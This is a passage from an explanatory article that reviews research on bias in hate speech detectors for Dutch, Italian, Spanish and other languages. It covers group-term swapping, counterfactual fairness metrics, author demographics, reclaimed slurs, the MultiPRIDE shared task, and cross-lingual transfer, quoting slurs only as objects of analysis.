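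Dutch grammar further complicated the list because most groups need two entries, a noun for the person (*Nederlander*) and an adjective (*Nederlands*). For simplicity, Bauer and colleagues left out plurals and inflected adjectives such as *Marokkaanse*. Omitting plurals matters because hostile generalisations tend to use them. A literal search for *marokkaan* does not find *Marokkanen*, the word a Dutch writer would use in the study's own opening example. The list is also uneven. Forty of the 85 terms concern nationality or migration, six concern religion and four skin colour, and none refers to Poles or Roma. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed relevant terms.

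Bauer and colleagues searched for the 85 terms in the Dutch data of IMSyPP, a project that the European Commission funded to counter online hate speech. The data consist of 28,578 comments from 2018 to 2020 on Twitter, the video site Dumpert and other platforms, labelled appropriate, inappropriate, offensive or violent. According to the description of a sister dataset, *Slovenian Twitter hate speech dataset IMSyPP-sl*, inappropriate posts are vulgar but target nobody, offensive posts include contempt and dehumanisation, and violent posts threaten or call for physical violence. Bauer and colleagues treat the offensive and violent labels as hate speech.

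The search found 2,649 posts, slightly more than half of them hateful. Some posts don't mention a group of people, such as one containing "Chinees gehaald", which refers to fetching a Chinese takeaway.

### Four ways to swap a group

The researchers swapped the groups in these posts by four methods. Each new sentence kept the label of the post it came from.

| Method | New sentences | Original | Failed swap |
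|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, free choice | 15,175 | "rood, zwart en groen" (red, black and green) | "student, docent en directeur" (student, teacher and principal) |
| Language model with the list | 21,562 | "iemand zwart maken" (to discredit someone) | "iemand wit maken" (to make someone white) |
| Sentence likelihood | 49,104 | "volwassen mensen" (adult people) | "jong mensen" (young people, with the wrong ending) |
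| Dictionary | 20,393 | "spreek Nederlands" (speak Dutch) | "spreek Latina" (speak Latina) |

With free choice, a large language model had to find the group in a post and pick a replacement itself. Its sentences were the most natural. It could rewrite a whole phrase where the grammar required it, and it sometimes replaced a typically Dutch name with an Arabic-sounding one, a swap no word list would produce. But it also mistook the colours of a football club for social groups. When the prompt included the Dutch list, the model followed it too literally and produced phrases such as "coming out as old".

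The likelihood method comes from Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues. It tries every term on the list and keeps a swap only if a language model finds the new sentence at least as probable as the original. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum over its words, each given the words before it:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

In "all Moroccans should go back to their country", the method should accept "Turks" as a replacement for "Moroccans" and reject "Germans", because people seldom say this about Germans. It should also reject ungrammatical swaps, but it accepted "jong mensen" where Dutch requires "jonge mensen". The original word, *volwassen*, never takes the extra *-e*, so a plain swap leaves the ending off. The method also produced "zielige Turks", in effect "pitiful Turkish", instead of "zielige Turk". The likely cause is the language model, GPT-2,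 an early OpenAI model trained mostly on English. Bauer and colleagues concede that it suits Dutch poorly.

For the dictionary method, the researchers sorted the terms by kind of group and part of speech, so that a gender noun could only replace another gender noun. This prevented most grammatical errors, except with words like *Chinees* that are both noun and adjective. It didn't prevent errors of meaning. The researchers corrected "spreek Latina" to "spreek Belgisch" ("speak Belgian"), but Belgian isn't a language either.

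### Counterfactual token fairness, worked through

To measure how much a swap changes a detector's output, Bauer and colleagues used counterfactual token fairness, which Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, had defined for English. For a sentence $x$ with a set of swapped versions $\Phi(x)$, the gap is the average change in the detector's score $f$:

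$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

One of Garg and colleagues' detectors gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02, a gap of 0.96. For the pair about Moroccan and Dutch troublemakers, the gap would be 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88.

A detector can have a small gap and still be wrong. Garg and colleagues also trained a "blind" detector, replacing every group on their list with the same placeholder. It gave both sentences 0.61, so the gap was zero, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would wrongly flag both instead of one.

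The Dutch study calculates the gap from labels instead of scores, so a pair counts as 1 if the detector flags only one of the two sentences and as 0 otherwise. Suppose the detector flags $k$ of the 85 versions of a template. The versions form 3,570 pairs, and $k(85-k)$ of them contain one flagged and one unflagged sentence:

| Versions flagged, out of 85 | Gap |
|---|---|
| 0 or 85 | 0 |
| 5 or 80 | 0.11 |
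| 20 or 65 | 0.36 |
| 42 or 43 | 0.51 |

The gap is the same whether the detector flags five versions or misses five, so the gap alone doesn't measure how many toxic sentences the detector catches.

### The test sentences and the results

For the test, the researchers took short templates from Dixon and colleagues' English sentences, such as "hug ..." and "destroy ...", and translated them into Dutch, which gave them 17 toxic and 17 harmless templates. They then put each of the 85 terms into each template, producing 2,890 sentences. Many of these sentences are ungrammatical because roughly four in ten of the terms are adjectives. For example, the adjective *Marokkaans* can't name a person to hug.

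The original detector was a version of BERTje, the Dutch language model, already fine-tuned on IMSyPP posts. Bauer and colleagues fine-tuned it further on the output of each swapping method, which gave four retrained detectors. In every column of this table, a lower value means a more equal result.

| Detector | Gap, harmless | Gap, toxic | Average gap | Parity difference | Odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
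| Original | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Language model, free choice | 0.011 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Language model with the list | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Sentence likelihood | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Dictionary | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

On harmless sentences, the original detector was most uneven among words for ideologies (0.46) and sexualities (0.43), and least uneven among words for ages (0.03). Retraining removed nearly all of these differences. On toxic sentences, the overall gap grew with every method. Among words for skin colour, however, it fell from 0.31 to between 0.11 and 0.27, which contradicts the paper's claim that the retrained detectors did no better than the original on toxic sentences for any kind of group. The skin colour result is fragile because it is based on only four words.

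### Fairer, or only more reluctant to flag

A gap of almost zero on harmless templates means that the retrained detectors flagged either nearly all versions of a template or nearly none. It was almost certainly nearly none, because they also flagged fewer real posts. In the IMSyPP test data, the original detector flagged 91% of the offensive posts, while the retrained ones flagged 80% or 81%. But the retrained detectors correctly left 81% to 84% of the appropriate posts unflagged, up from 72%.

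The two group measures fit this explanation. Half of the test sentences about each group are toxic, so a group's flagging rate is the average of its true positive rate and its false positive rate. If no group has any false positives, the parity difference is exactly half the odds difference. That is the ratio for all four retrained detectors, allowing for rounding, so their parity differences add no information to their odds differences, which measure how unequally the detectors catch toxic sentences about different groups. The original detector's parity difference is well over half its odds difference, so its groups must have differed in both kinds of error.

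Flagging fewer sentences overall could alone produce much of the pattern. A sentence like "hug Turk" contains little besides the group that could trigger a flag, so a detector that flags less passes it whatever the group, and the gap between groups shrinks. On toxic templates the gap grows instead. If a detector goes from flagging 80 of the 85 versions to flagging 68, its gap rises from 0.11 to 0.32, and the people named in the 12 newly missed sentences lose protection.

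Fewer false alarms are still useful, since most posts on a platform are harmless. But raising the original detector's threshold would also make it flag fewer posts. A fair comparison would raise the threshold until the original detector flagged as few harmless posts as a retrained detector, then compare the two detectors' gaps on toxic posts.

A second control would be to train the original model further on ordinary, unswapped posts. This matters because in Nozza and colleagues' English experiment, random tweets alone produced much of the reduction in false positives. Bauer and colleagues accept that extra data may explain part of their gains in accuracy, and leave such experiments to later work.

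It is also unclear whether the gains extend to words outside the list. Garg and colleagues tested this in English by keeping some terms out of training. Their strongest method adds a penalty during training whenever a swap changes the detector's output. It reduced the gap on harmless comments from 0.140 to 0.002 for the terms used in training, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for those kept out. The Dutch test uses the same 85 terms as the retraining, so it doesn't measure how the detectors would treat a sentence about a group that isn't on the list, such as Poles.

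### The accuracy figures

Bauer and colleagues also report that the likelihood and dictionary methods gave the most accurate detectors, and suggest that the language models' sentences may have introduced noise. Their overall F1 scores seem to support this, but the scores appear to mix two kinds of average. The last column gives the macro F1, recalculated from the published scores of the four classes:

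| Detector | Accuracy | F1 as reported | Macro F1, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Language model, free choice | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Language model with the list | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Sentence likelihood | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Dictionary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The reported F1 matches the macro average in the two language model rows. In the other three rows, it looks like a weighted average, in which each class counts in proportion to its number of posts, because the reported recall equals the accuracy. Weighted-average recall always equals accuracy, since both are the number of correct answers divided by the number of posts. Recall and accuracy differ in the language model rows.

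When all five detectors are scored with the same average, their results are almost equal. The apparent 18-point gap between the swapping methods disappears, and so does the evidence that the language models' sentences did harm. Plain accuracy rose by two to four points over the original, but recall on offensive posts was lower.

### Why the least grammatical method did best

The likelihood method wrote some of the worst Dutch and still produced the most equal detector. The composition of its sentences suggests why. From the counts that Bauer and colleagues publish, one can work out how often each kind of group appears in a sentence labelled as hateful:

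| Training sentences | Lowest share hateful | Highest share hateful | Odds difference after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source posts, before swapping | Age, 38% | Ideology, 66% | – |
| Language model, free choice | Age, 40% | Ideology, 68% | 0.18 |
| Language model with the list | Age, 44% | Ideology, 66% | 0.25 |
| Dictionary | Age, 38% | Ideology, 70% | 0.36 |
| Sentence likelihood | Sexuality, 53% | Gender, 55% | 0.11 |

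The dictionary method replaced group terms only with others of the same kind. If a post about communists was hateful, so were its copies about populists and feminists, and words for ideologies remained a sign of hatred. The method also increased the share of nationalities among the group terms from about a fifth in the source posts to nearly three quarters, because nationalities have many possible substitutes. The likelihood method, whose filter handled Dutch very poorly, spread terms of every kind across all the posts. Afterwards, no kind of group predicted the label better than any other, which Dixon and colleagues had tried to achieve by adding harmless sentences about gay people.

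This can't be the whole explanation, because free choice barely changed the imbalance and still achieved an odds difference of 0.18. The likelihood method also produced more than twice as many sentences as any other method. But if balance is the main factor, keeping swaps grammatical matters less for training than one would expect, though it matters more for testing, where an ungrammatical sentence may change the score for reasons unrelated to the group.

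### Should swapped sentences always get the same score?

Garg and colleagues warn that some pairs are not symmetrical. For example, "That's so gay" is an insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Requiring equal scores for both would teach a detector to ignore the word that makes the first sentence offensive. They saw signs of this in their own results. Their most strongly equalised detector missed 83 toxic comments containing group terms, all of which the ordinary detector had caught. In 27 of those comments, swapping the group term would have changed how toxic the comment was.

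Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues make the argument for hate speech, where stereotypes attach to particular groups. Telling Mexicans to "go back" to their country is still hateful if "Mexicans" becomes "Hispanics", but makes little sense if it becomes "women". To test whether sentence likelihood can detect such ties, they took 500 posts from the social network Gab in which the original group was the most probable of all 77 terms, and hid the group. Three readers, choosing from four options, identified the hidden group 75% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the posts did contain strong hints of their target.

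They then trained English detectors to give a post and its swapped version equal scores, but only when the swap passed the likelihood filter. On Gab posts, the F1 score stayed at 73.3 and the gap on neutral template sentences more than halved. Equalising scores for all swaps of harmless posts, as Garg and colleagues had proposed, left that gap unchanged and lowered F1 to 70.0. The filter is only moderately reliable, though. When the researchers themselves chose the better of two swaps, they agreed with the filter 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

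Bauer and colleagues answer this question both ways. Their opening example requires equal scores for Moroccans and the Dutch, but their likelihood method assumes that "Turks" can replace "Moroccans" in a hostile sentence and "Germans" can't. The right approach depends on the definition of hate speech. If the definition covers every nationality, "All Dutch are troublemakers" is as hateful as the sentence about Moroccans, but if it covers only vulnerable groups, the scores should differ.

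The Dutch list has the same problem with *boer* ("farmer") and *student*. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends HateCheck to other languages, labels a German sentence about not being able to stand politicians as non-hateful, because a profession is not a protected group. By that standard, replacing "Muslim" with "farmer" in a hateful sentence should change its label.

None of this justifies unequal scores on harmless sentences. "I live with two ..." is harmless whoever the housemates are, and exceptions are rare (Garg and colleagues mention "black power" and "white power"). The improvement on harmless templates is therefore easier to interpret than the worsening on toxic ones. But the toxic templates were short and deliberately free of stereotypes, so the larger gaps on them are probably real failures for most pairs of groups.

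### Swapping in Spanish, Italian and German

Dutch adjectives gave the researchers trouble, but swapping groups requires more changes in some other languages. In Spanish, "Todos los inmigrantes son vagos" ("All immigrants are lazy") becomes "Todas las mujeres son vagas" when the group is changed to women. Changing only the noun gives "Todos los mujeres son vagos", in which three words have the wrong gender. The correct version differs from the original in four words, so a different score might come from *vagas* being rarer than *vagos* in the training data rather than from the word for women. Italian has the same problem.

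In German, a noun's ending can also depend on its case. "I know the Syrian" is "Ich kenne den Syrer", but "I know the Turk" is "Ich kenne den Türken", not "den Türke", although both nouns are masculine.

The simplest solution is to swap only words that behave the same way grammatically, as AMI did with its nine feminine nouns, but that rules out comparing women with immigrants. Names are more flexible. The Spanish test in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* uses immigrants' first names to represent the group, and swapping one man's name for another's doesn't change the grammar. However, a name is not a reliable sign of origin, and few hateful posts about a whole group contain one.

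Researchers can also write the variants in advance. *Bias Beyond English* (2023), which tests software that rates how positive or negative a text is, uses templates built with native speakers. The Spanish templates account for gender agreement, and the German ones for both agreement and noun endings. Chinese needed no such adjustments. The method is accurate but limited to sentences written for the purpose.

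To convert ordinary sentences, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, automated the repair. Their example turns "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("The German engineer is very skilled") into "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". The program first works out how the words depend on each other, and then changes the gender of one noun. Next it infers which other words have to change, and finally it produces their new forms. For the inference, it looks for the most probable set of grammatical tags $m$, given the tree of dependencies $T$ and the parts of speech $p$:

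$$P(m \mid T, p) \propto \prod_{(i,j,\ell) \in T} \phi_i(m_i)\,\psi(m_i, m_j \mid p_i, p_j, \ell)$$

The factor $\psi$ is high when two linked words agree in the way their relation $\ell$ requires, as an adjective agrees with its noun. The factor $\phi$ is higher when a word is left unchanged, so that the program makes no more changes than necessary.

In Spanish, about 90% of the resulting word forms were correct. The program rarely changed a word it should have left alone, but it found only about 74% of the needed changes. If its misses were independent, a sentence that needs three changes would be fully correct about 40% of the time. It had particular trouble with phrases like "un ingeniero y escritor" ("an engineer and writer"), because two nouns joined by "and" can have different genders and the program couldn't detect that both referred to the same person. It also only switches a noun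 between its masculine and feminine forms, so swapping immigrants for women would require an extra step.

Large language models can rewrite the whole sentence, and recent ones should make fewer agreement errors than the 2019 program. Changes in meaning are harder to rule out. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) examines rewrites by language models in several languages, including German and Spanish. Some of the models only inserted a negation, produced texts that contradicted themselves, or switched to another language. A Spanish or Italian version of the Dutch study would therefore still need native speakers to check that each swapped sentence is grammatical and that the original label still fits.

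## Errors that depend on who wrote the post

The Dutch and Italian tests change the group a sentence mentions and don't account for who wrote it. But whether a post is hateful sometimes depends on its writer. Marra, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *How is the reclamation of slurs perceived in Italian?*, quote a tweet about gay people who call each other *finocchio*, *frocio* or *ricchione*, all insults for gay men. The tweet's writer adds, "If I say it, I'd be a homophobe."

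### Why the text is not enough

Members of an insulted group sometimes use the insult among themselves out of pride or affection or as a joke, which linguists call reclamation. Suppose that 100 people post the same short greeting containing *froci*, an Italian slur for gay men. Of these, 70 are gay people writing to friends and 30 are strangers insulting a gay couple. A detector that uses only the text gives all 100 posts the same score. If it flags them, it wrongly flags 70 posts, and if it doesn't, it misses 30 insults. More training data would not help, because the posts differ only in who wrote them and in what conversation.

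Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, measured how much the assumed author of a post matters in English. For each of three slurs, against Black people, gay men and women, members of the insulted group judged 100 posts. They said whether they would want each post reported as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. The researchers then compared the share who said yes with the score from Jigsaw's Perspective API, which gives only one score per post. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 when annotators assumed a Black author and 0.14 when they assumed an outsider. For "bitch", the difference was slightly larger when they assumed an outsider (0.22 against 0.18), and for the slur against gay men the assumed author made almost no difference. Only six to nine people judged each slur, all recruited through organisations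 for AI researchers, so only the n-word result is large enough to take seriously.

### A corpus with guessed authors

Measuring whether a detector makes more mistakes on some people's posts than on others' requires information about who wrote them. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) tried to provide this information for tweets in five languages in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*. They requested 16 published Twitter datasets and obtained seven. The Italian tweets come from Sanguinetti and colleagues' corpus on immigrants, Muslims and Roma, and the Spanish ones come from HatEval.

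Huang and colleagues estimated tweet authors' demographics from their profiles and deliberately ignored the text of the tweets. Davidson and colleagues had inferred race from the language of tweets, so the same words could affect both an author's assigned group and the detector's score. For Huang and colleagues, Face++, a commercial face recognition service, estimated age, gender and race from the profile photo, and Google Maps turned coordinates or place names into countries. The researchers then divided each attribute into two groups: younger or older than the median, male or female, white or non-white, and inside or outside one main country, such as Spain for the Spanish tweets.

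Three crowdworkers judged the photos of 50 users per language as a check on Face++'s estimates. The last three columns show how often Face++ matched their majority judgment.

| Language | Authors | Posts | Recorded as white | Age | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64,067 | 83,077 | 51% | 86% | 90% | 94% |
| Italian | 3,810 | 5,671 | 98% | 82% | 96% | 98% |
| Polish | 86 | 10,919 | 90% | 88% | 96% | 98% |
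| Portuguese | 600 | 1,852 | 51% | 82% | 78% | 92% |
| Spanish | 4,600 | 4,831 | 55% | 76% | 82% | 90% |

On average, the software agreed with the crowdworkers 83% of the time on age, 88% on race and 94% on gender. But the crowdworkers saw the same kind of evidence as the software, so their labels may not match how the users would describe themselves. The 96% for race in Italian is especially weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that always answered "white" would do about as well. That figure reflects two errors in 50. At the same rate, the software would mislabel about 150 of the 3,810 Italian authors, twice the number recorded as non-white. Huang and colleagues left race and country out of their fairness results for Italian and Polish because the groups were so uneven.

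### Error gaps by language

The researchers trained four classifiers and measured fairness by the equality difference. For false positives, this adds up how far each group's rate lies from the overall rate:

$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{d} |\text{FPR}_d - \text{FPR}|$$

With only two groups, the overall rate lies between the groups' rates, so their differences from it add up to the gap between the groups. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of women's harmless posts, 20% of men's and 16% overall, the measure is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. The same calculation with false negative rates gives the gap in missed hate speech.

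This table gives the gaps in percentage points for the recurrent neural network, which Huang and colleagues found the most stable of their classifiers.

| Language | AUC | Age, missed hate | Age, wrong flags | Gender, missed hate | Gender, wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Italian | 0.76 | 4 | 19 | 9 | 8 |
| Polish | 0.82 | 34 | 9 | 34 | 5 |
| Portuguese | 0.63 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
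| Spanish | 0.72 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

Between racial groups, the same network's rate of wrong flags differed by six points in English and five in Portuguese. Its rate of missed hate speech differed by one point in English and seven in Portuguese. The largest gaps by country were in Spanish. Logistic regression, the best classifier for that language, had a 15-point gap between authors in Spain and authors elsewhere, both in missed hate speech and in wrong flags. Differences in vocabulary between countries could explain part of these gaps.

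The measure drops the sign of each difference, and the published results don't show which group fared worse. For example, the Italian network wrongly flagged one age group far more often than the other, but it is unclear whether that was the older or the younger group.

Several of the gaps also come from very few posts or people. The test set was 15% of the data, which for Portuguese means about 280 posts, about 57 of them hateful. A ten-point gap between men and women in the rate of missed hate speech amounts to about three posts. The Polish test set was larger, but its posts came from 86 people, about 28 of them women, so a few prolific authors could account for the 34-point gap. Because the researchers split posts at random, the same Polish authors appear in both the training and the test data.

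The differences between age groups in how often harmless posts were wrongly flagged are more reliable for English and Italian. The Italian test set had about 685 harmless posts. If these were split roughly evenly between the age groups, chance alone would rarely produce even a seven-point gap.

BERT had the smallest gaps in most comparisons, but it was close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.58 in English and between 0.47 and 0.52 in the other languages. A detector that can't tell hateful posts from harmless ones will often make similar mistakes whoever wrote the post, so BERT's small gaps are not a reason to choose it. Huang and colleagues suggest that BERT did badly because it had learned from Wikipedia, whose articles are unlike tweets. That can't be the whole reason, since Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues later got their best results on the same Spanish tweets from a version of BERT. A fault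 in the training seems more likely.

A detector can treat authors differently without seeing their profiles, because groups differ in how they write. Huang and colleagues' simple classifiers predicted authors' attributes better than chance from the words of the English tweets alone, and predicted age best. Huang and colleagues also found that variants of the n-word were more typical of white authors than of non-white authors, the reverse of Davidson and colleagues' result, and took this as evidence that race should be inferred independently of the text. But the ten words that best predicted race also included "freebsd", a computer operating system, and "wadhwa", a surname, so a few very active users or arguments may have shaped the list.

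### The objection to guessing race from faces

Huang and colleagues concede that no one can conclusively determine a person's race or gender from a photograph, that their categories are coarse, and that the software's errors may be unfair. The software has no category for non-binary people, may put people in categories they reject, and may make more mistakes about some groups than others. The Twitter users also did not agree to be classified this way.

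The researchers defend using inferred attributes by arguing that true information about authors is very hard to get, and that a difference in performance between the inferred groups is still real. If a detector does worse on users whom Face++ labels non-white, it treats those users worse, however they describe themselves. To protect privacy, they published the inferred attributes without user names, photos or coordinates.

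The defence works for showing that some inequality exists, but less well for showing how large it is or whom it affects. Suppose two groups are equally large and the software mislabels 18% of each at random, which would match its accuracy on race in Spanish. Then 18% of the people recorded in each group belong to the other, and the measured gap is only 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 times the true gap. Random mistakes therefore make bias look smaller. Mistakes that follow a pattern can also create a false gap, for example if the software misjudges mostly poor photos and people with poor photos also write differently. Removing the photos from the published data doesn't undo the decision to run strangers' faces through a commercial service.

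Self-reported attributes avoid most of these problems but are scarce, one of the reasons why so few fairness studies look at authors.

### When groups post different amounts of hate

Even with perfect information about authors, unequal flagging rates would not prove bias, because groups may differ in how much hate speech they post. Hilte, Markov and colleagues (2023), in *Who are the haters?*, studied 10,356 Facebook comments on news about migrants and LGBT people, from mainstream outlets in Flanders, Britain, Slovenia and Croatia. Annotators read whole threads, labelled the comments, and worked out the commenters' gender and age from their profiles by hand. The researchers left out people whose profiles were unclear. The published counts give these shares of comments labelled as hate speech:

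| Language | Men | Women | Up to 25 | 26–35 | 36–65 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 61% | 45% | 41% | 54% | 58% | 64% |
| English | 43% | 31% | 26% | 40% | 38% | 51% |
| Slovenian | 51% | 40% | 38% | 41% | 51% | 48% |
| Croatian | 61% | 51% | 44% | 55% | 63% | 57% |

The shares are high because the topics attract hostility and the label also covers swearing that attacks nobody. They are weak evidence of what men or women post in general.

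In all four languages, men posted more hate speech than women, and the youngest group posted the least. Dutch was the only language in which the age pattern clearly differed by gender over the whole range. According to the fitted model, the chance that a woman's comment was hateful was 22% for those aged 25 or younger and 49% for those aged 26 to 35, and then stayed level. Hilte and colleagues call this a "hate plateau" but do not explain it. For men, the chance kept rising with age, from 51% in the youngest group to 75% in the oldest. Privacy rules kept the researchers from recording which comments came from the same person, so a few very active commenters could have influenced the results for the smaller groups.

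Demographic parity is therefore as misleading here as it is for groups that attract different amounts of hate speech. A detector that made no mistakes on the Dutch comments would still have a parity difference of 0.16. Equalizing men's and women's flagging rates would mean missing more hate speech by men or wrongly flagging more harmless comments by women.

A detector with equal error rates for two groups can still be wrong more often when it flags one group's comments. Suppose it catches 80% of the hateful comments and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, for men and women alike. About 7% of the flags on men's comments would then be wrong, against 13% of those on women's, because a larger share of the women's comments were harmless.

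Hilte and colleagues propose that detectors use age and gender profiles. This might raise accuracy, but it would also create a new bias. If a comment's wording were completely ambiguous, a detector using the Dutch figures would give it a score of about 0.75 for a man over 65 and 0.22 for a woman under 25. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag him and not her for the same words, solely because of what other people of his age and gender post. Most sentences mean the same thing when an old man writes them, unlike *frocio*, whose meaning can depend on whether the speaker is gay.

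It would be useful to run a detector on these comments and compare its errors by age and gender. Outsiders can't do this with the public dataset from Markov, Hilte and colleagues (2022), because it includes the label, age group, gender and language for each comment but not the text.

### Who may use a reclaimed slur in Italian

Marra and colleagues surveyed 279 people, nearly all of whom grew up in Italy, and found that 78% of the LGBT+ respondents had used slurs in a reclaimed way, as had about 32% of the others. A rule that allowed reclaimed slurs only from members of the group would therefore not match how people use them.

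Respondents also disagreed about who may use the words. About three quarters of the LGBT+ respondents chose several answers and extended the right to people close to the community, such as friends. Of the 34 who chose a single answer, 47% said only LGBT+ people, and the rest were split equally between "anyone" and "no one". Among non-LGBT+ respondents who chose a single answer, "anyone" was the most common, at 46%. The researchers spread the questionnaire through their own networks, and the LGBT+ respondents were younger on average, so the percentages don't describe Italians as a whole. But they suggest that a rule based only on the speaker's identity would lead to errors on posts by friends and allies.

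The standard test sentences for languages other than English are little help in finding these errors. *Multilingual HateCheck* dropped the reclaimed slurs in the English original because most of its ten languages had no direct equivalents, although two of them, Italian and Spanish, have reclaimed slurs.

### The MultiPRIDE competition

EVALITA held the first multilingual competition on the subject in 2026, using 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, 2026). The organisers searched existing collections for slurs and other words connected with LGBTQ+ people, and kept posts that also contained words such as "pride", "rainbow" or "rights". Five native speakers judged whether each post used the term in a reclaimed way, and the majority decided. The organisers tried to balance these panels by gender and by whether the annotators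 were LGBTQ+.

The annotators agreed far more in Italian than in the other languages. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.60 in Italian, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.16 in English. Low agreement doesn't come only from outsiders misunderstanding the words. Chance and colleagues' annotators all belonged to the group in question, yet their alpha for the type of reclamation was between 0.05 and 0.18.

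Nineteen teams took part. They first had to classify posts from the text alone, and for Italian and Spanish they could also enter a version that included the author's short biography. The organisers ranked systems by macro F1. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out how many posts the best system in each ranking got right:

| Ranking | Macro F1 | Reclaimed posts found | Other posts wrongly called reclaimed |
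|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, text only | 0.90 | 110 of 139 | 15 |
| Italian, with biography | 0.90 | 117 of 139 | 22 |
| Spanish, text only | 0.78 | 52 of 88 | 28 |
| Spanish, with biography | 0.74 | 35 of 88 | 8 |
| English, text only | 0.64 | 22 of 59 | 45 |

If a platform used the winning English system to protect reclaimed slurs from removal, it would fail to protect 37 of the 59 reclaimed posts and would wrongly protect 45 others. Those 45 are not necessarily hateful, because "not reclaimed" also covers ordinary uses of words like "queer". The system used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and was the only winner to rely on a large language model. The same team placed near the bottom in Italian. Newer models may well do better, but the annotators' disagreement would still make an English score hard to interpret.

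The Italian results look better than they are, as the organisers partly acknowledge. The word *trans*, which is not normally a slur, accounts for 451 of the Italian test examples labelled as not reclaimed and only five of the reclaimed ones. *Forcio* and its variants, which respell *frocio* with two letters swapped, appear 61 times in reclaimed posts and never in the others. A simple word list could therefore sort much of the test set. The difficult cases are words like *frocio* and *froci* in their usual spelling (43 reclaimed, 105 not) and *ricchione* (14 and 15). The organisers don't report results for each word, which would better show whether the systems can recognise reclamation.

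Searching for words like "pride" probably also made the task easier. A gay man joking with a friend doesn't usually mention a rainbow, so a system trained to rely on that cue may mislabel his joke as an insult.

### Does it help to know the author?

The organisers expected biographies to help because reclamation depends so much on the speaker. But 15 of the 24 comparable runs, which include the organisers' own baselines, did worse with biographies than without. The largest gain was 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15. Teams blamed biographies such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which don't help a system interpret the slur. The result shows that short biographies are weak evidence of who someone is, but it doesn't show that the speaker's identity is irrelevant.

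In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained one model to estimate from tweets and biographies whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, and combined it with another trained to detect reclamation. Their better run scored 0.86 in Italian, against 0.90 for the organisers' baseline, which placed the biography next to the post. In Spanish, both scored 0.70.

Tedeschini and Fasulo state that they don't endorse using the model to identify or expose anyone's LGBTQ+ identity. A platform that used it to protect reclaimed slurs would still have to estimate its users' sexual orientation or gender identity. The platform could remove a harmless post if it guessed wrong, and a leak of its correct guesses could endanger users who had told nobody.

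## Moving detectors from English to other languages

The MultiPRIDE teams could train on labelled posts in all three of their languages, but such posts are scarce in most languages. Developers therefore often train a detector on English posts and use it on another language. This is called cross-lingual transfer, or "zero-shot" transfer when the detector sees no labelled posts in the new language. Transfer saves much labelling, but English posts contain no information about how Italians swear or which minorities Indonesians insult, and any bias in the English data may carry over too.

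### How a detector trained on English can label Italian

Transfer usually relies on a multilingual language model such as mBERT, which learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages. It uses the same internal weights for every language, so sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar internal representations, whatever language they are in. A representation is a list of numbers $v$, and developers add a final layer that turns it into a score:

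$$f(v) = \sigma(w \cdot v + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Developers adjust $w$ and $b$, and usually the rest of the model too, until the scores match the labels on English posts. If the model represents "Odio gli immigrati" much as it represents "I hate immigrants", the Italian sentence gets almost the same score, even though the detector was trained without any Italian labels.

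Moving a detector from English to another language fails if the model was trained on too little text in that language to represent it well. It also fails if the model captures the literal meaning of words but speakers use them to mean something else.

Jiang and Zubiaga's *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection* (2024) reviews 67 papers on transferring detectors between languages and sorts the methods by whether they transfer training examples, features or a trained model's parameters. Translating English posts into Italian and training a detector on the translations, for example, would transfer training examples.

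### Swearing that English data do not explain

In *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, Nozza (2021) tested mBERT separately on hatred of immigrants and hatred of women. The English and Spanish tweets came from HatEval, and the Italian ones from the 2018 editions of HaSpeeDe and AMI. The table gives macro F1.

| Trained on | Tested on | Immigrants | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
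| Italian | Italian | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| English | Italian | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | Italian | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| English | Spanish | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Italian | Spanish | 0.67 | 0.46 |

A detector trained on English identified hatred of immigrants in Spanish as well as one trained on Spanish did, but it lost 19 points in Italian. For hatred of women, transfer failed in both languages. A score of 0.34 is about what a program would get by giving every tweet the same label, if half of them were misogynous.

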